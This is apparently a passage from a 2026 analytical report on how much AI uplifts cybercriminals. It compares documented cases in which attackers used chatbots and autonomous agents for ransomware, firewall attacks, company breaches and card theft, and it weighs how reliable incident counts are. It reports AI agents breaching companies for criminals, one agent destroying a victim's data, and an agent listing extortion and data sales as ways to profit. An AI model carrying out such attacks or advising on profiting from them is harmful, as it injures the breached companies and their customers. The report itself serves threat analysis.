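| 10 | Organisations against which the gang used the agent, according to Gambit | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 8 | Targets in a separate set of attacks that Gambit links to Aurora with medium confidence | Infosecurity Magazine |
| More than 20 | Organisations that one member of the gang attacked from April to July | CloudSEK |
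| 33 | Victims that Ransomware.live lists for the whole gang | The Hacker News |

Adding these figures together would count some victims more than once. Gambit and CloudSEK apparently studied the same exposed server, and four of CloudSEK's organisations also appear on the gang's leak site, where it names victims. Leak sites may also omit companies that paid, because a gang usually names a company after failing to get a ransom. None of the figures counts attacks that succeeded because of AI. Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins.

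### Sorting the cases by kind of help

| Case | Attacker's skill, as investigators judged it | Main help from AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller (Anthropic) | Dependent on AI for central parts | Code | Ransomware offered for sale |
| Denial-of-service operator (Cisco Talos) | Little grasp of programming | Code | Working tool that was hard to fix or extend |
| Firewall attacker (Amazon) | Limited | Plans and code | More than 600 firewalls, but little success against well-protected systems |
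| React2Shell operator (Cisco Talos) | Novice-to-intermediate developer, intermediate at intrusions | Code, with an agent running some of the work | Data from 54 systems |
| Attacker on a hijacked server (OALABS Research) | Low | Agent | At least 14 companies breached |
| Aurora (Infosecurity Magazine) | Experienced | Agent | Faster work inside networks that the gang could already enter |

None of the six attackers relied only on a chatbot's explanations. This could mean that explanations seldom help anyone enough to harm a victim, which would fit the results of RAND's human trial. But investigators also rarely see logs of such explanations, so the lack of cases is weak evidence. The attacker in the Amazon case came closest, by asking for plans, and had the most trouble in networks where a plan had to be adapted.

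Cisco Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices in its collection produced tools that technically worked but couldn't develop them further. In contrast, the highly skilled operators of a framework called Hephaestus divided attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents, which could examine a target, break in and establish lasting access without human help.

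The comparison is partly circular, because the investigators judged skill from the same files that showed the results. A person whose project turned out badly will tend to look unskilled. Talos also chose its examples to show a range of cases and doesn't report how many attackers it found at each skill level.

The OALABS attacker achieved a good deal with little apparent skill, which seems to contradict Talos's findings. The two men's tasks may explain much of the difference. Talos's denial-of-service operator had to keep one piece of software running, so he had to fix every fault. The OALABS attacker needed an exploit to work only once per company and could abandon any company where it failed. Prior skill probably matters less to someone who can choose easy targets and have an agent retry than to someone who has to build a lasting product or enter one particular network.

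### Making money and staying hidden

OALABS found nothing in the logs confirming that the attacker made money. He had asked the agent how to profit from the stolen data and eventually got a list of options, including extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. A report titled "Goldmine" ranked the victims by projected value. He would still have had to find a buyer or a victim who would pay.

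He might still have sold data in a private chat that left no trace in the agent's files. By contrast, CloudSEK got access to the site where the Aurora gang negotiated with its victims, saw one victim agree on a payment and traced the money into a laundering network. The Hacker News reports that the members who carried out attacks kept between 54% and 79% of a ransom and the administrators took the rest. Someone accepted into such a gang gets its negotiation site and laundering arrangements along with the ransomware.

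Some crimes make money without a buyer or negotiation. In one Cisco Talos case, a Turkish-speaking operator got into other people's file-sharing software, mostly through default passwords, and used their computers to mine cryptocurrency. At the peak, 582 machines were connected, and payment records show that money reached the operator's wallet. This is the clearest proof of income in the collection, but it provides little evidence about uplift because the investigators rated the operator as intermediate and the recovered conversations don't connect AI to the creation of the mining tools.

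AI agents may be making theft cheap enough for even someone who is bad at making money from stolen data to cover the cost. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an operator who left three open-source agent systems to attack online shops almost unattended. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. The campaign cost about $25 a company and took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies. Stolen cards still have to be sold or used, however, and the interim findings don't establish how skilled the operator was.

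Concealment is harder to judge from these cases because attackers who hid successfully would not appear in them. Aurora's experienced operators also exposed a server. The logs can still show the kinds of mistakes people make. The OALABS attacker ran his agents on a server whose owner noticed, asked Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name and location, and later confirmed his home internet address while investigating a problem on one of his own machines. The agent could carry out the break-ins, but it did not protect him from these mistakes.

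Agents can also make an attack easier to notice. In Sela's case, an agent's cleanup routine destroyed one victim's data, which a company is much more likely to notice than a quiet theft. Detection hurts attackers who want to sell data or come back later more than those who only want to get in once.

### Why the autumn totals do not count novices

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

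Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate rose roughly eightfold or more. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

Both reports are equally consistent with many novices who can now complete simple attacks and with a few experienced criminals who attack more targets. Sela's operator compromised at least 27 companies in six days. At that pace, about a dozen such operators could cause 830 breaches in 16 days. There is no evidence that this happened in Japan, but the calculation shows how little we can infer about the number of attackers from the number of victims.

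The use of known attack methods doesn't show how skilled the attackers were. Attackers of every skill level use them, and an agent may choose the same method for a novice as for an expert. The number of incident reports can also rise without more attacks. A single break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports, and companies may report more readily when AI attacks are in the news.

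The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 177 published cases for 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 for all of 2025. AI carried out some of the attack work in 79 of the 2026 cases (45%), up from 13 (16%) the year before. According to the tracker, its counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up. Agents leave logs that investigators can find, so a shift from chatbots to agents would increase the number of documented cases even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

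To count novices, investigators would need to know who the attackers were and what they had done before. Arrest records could help. The histories of accounts that AI companies ban could also help, if the companies recorded whether each person's earliest conversations showed any knowledge of hacking. Neither source would include people who run open-weight models on their own computers and don't get caught.
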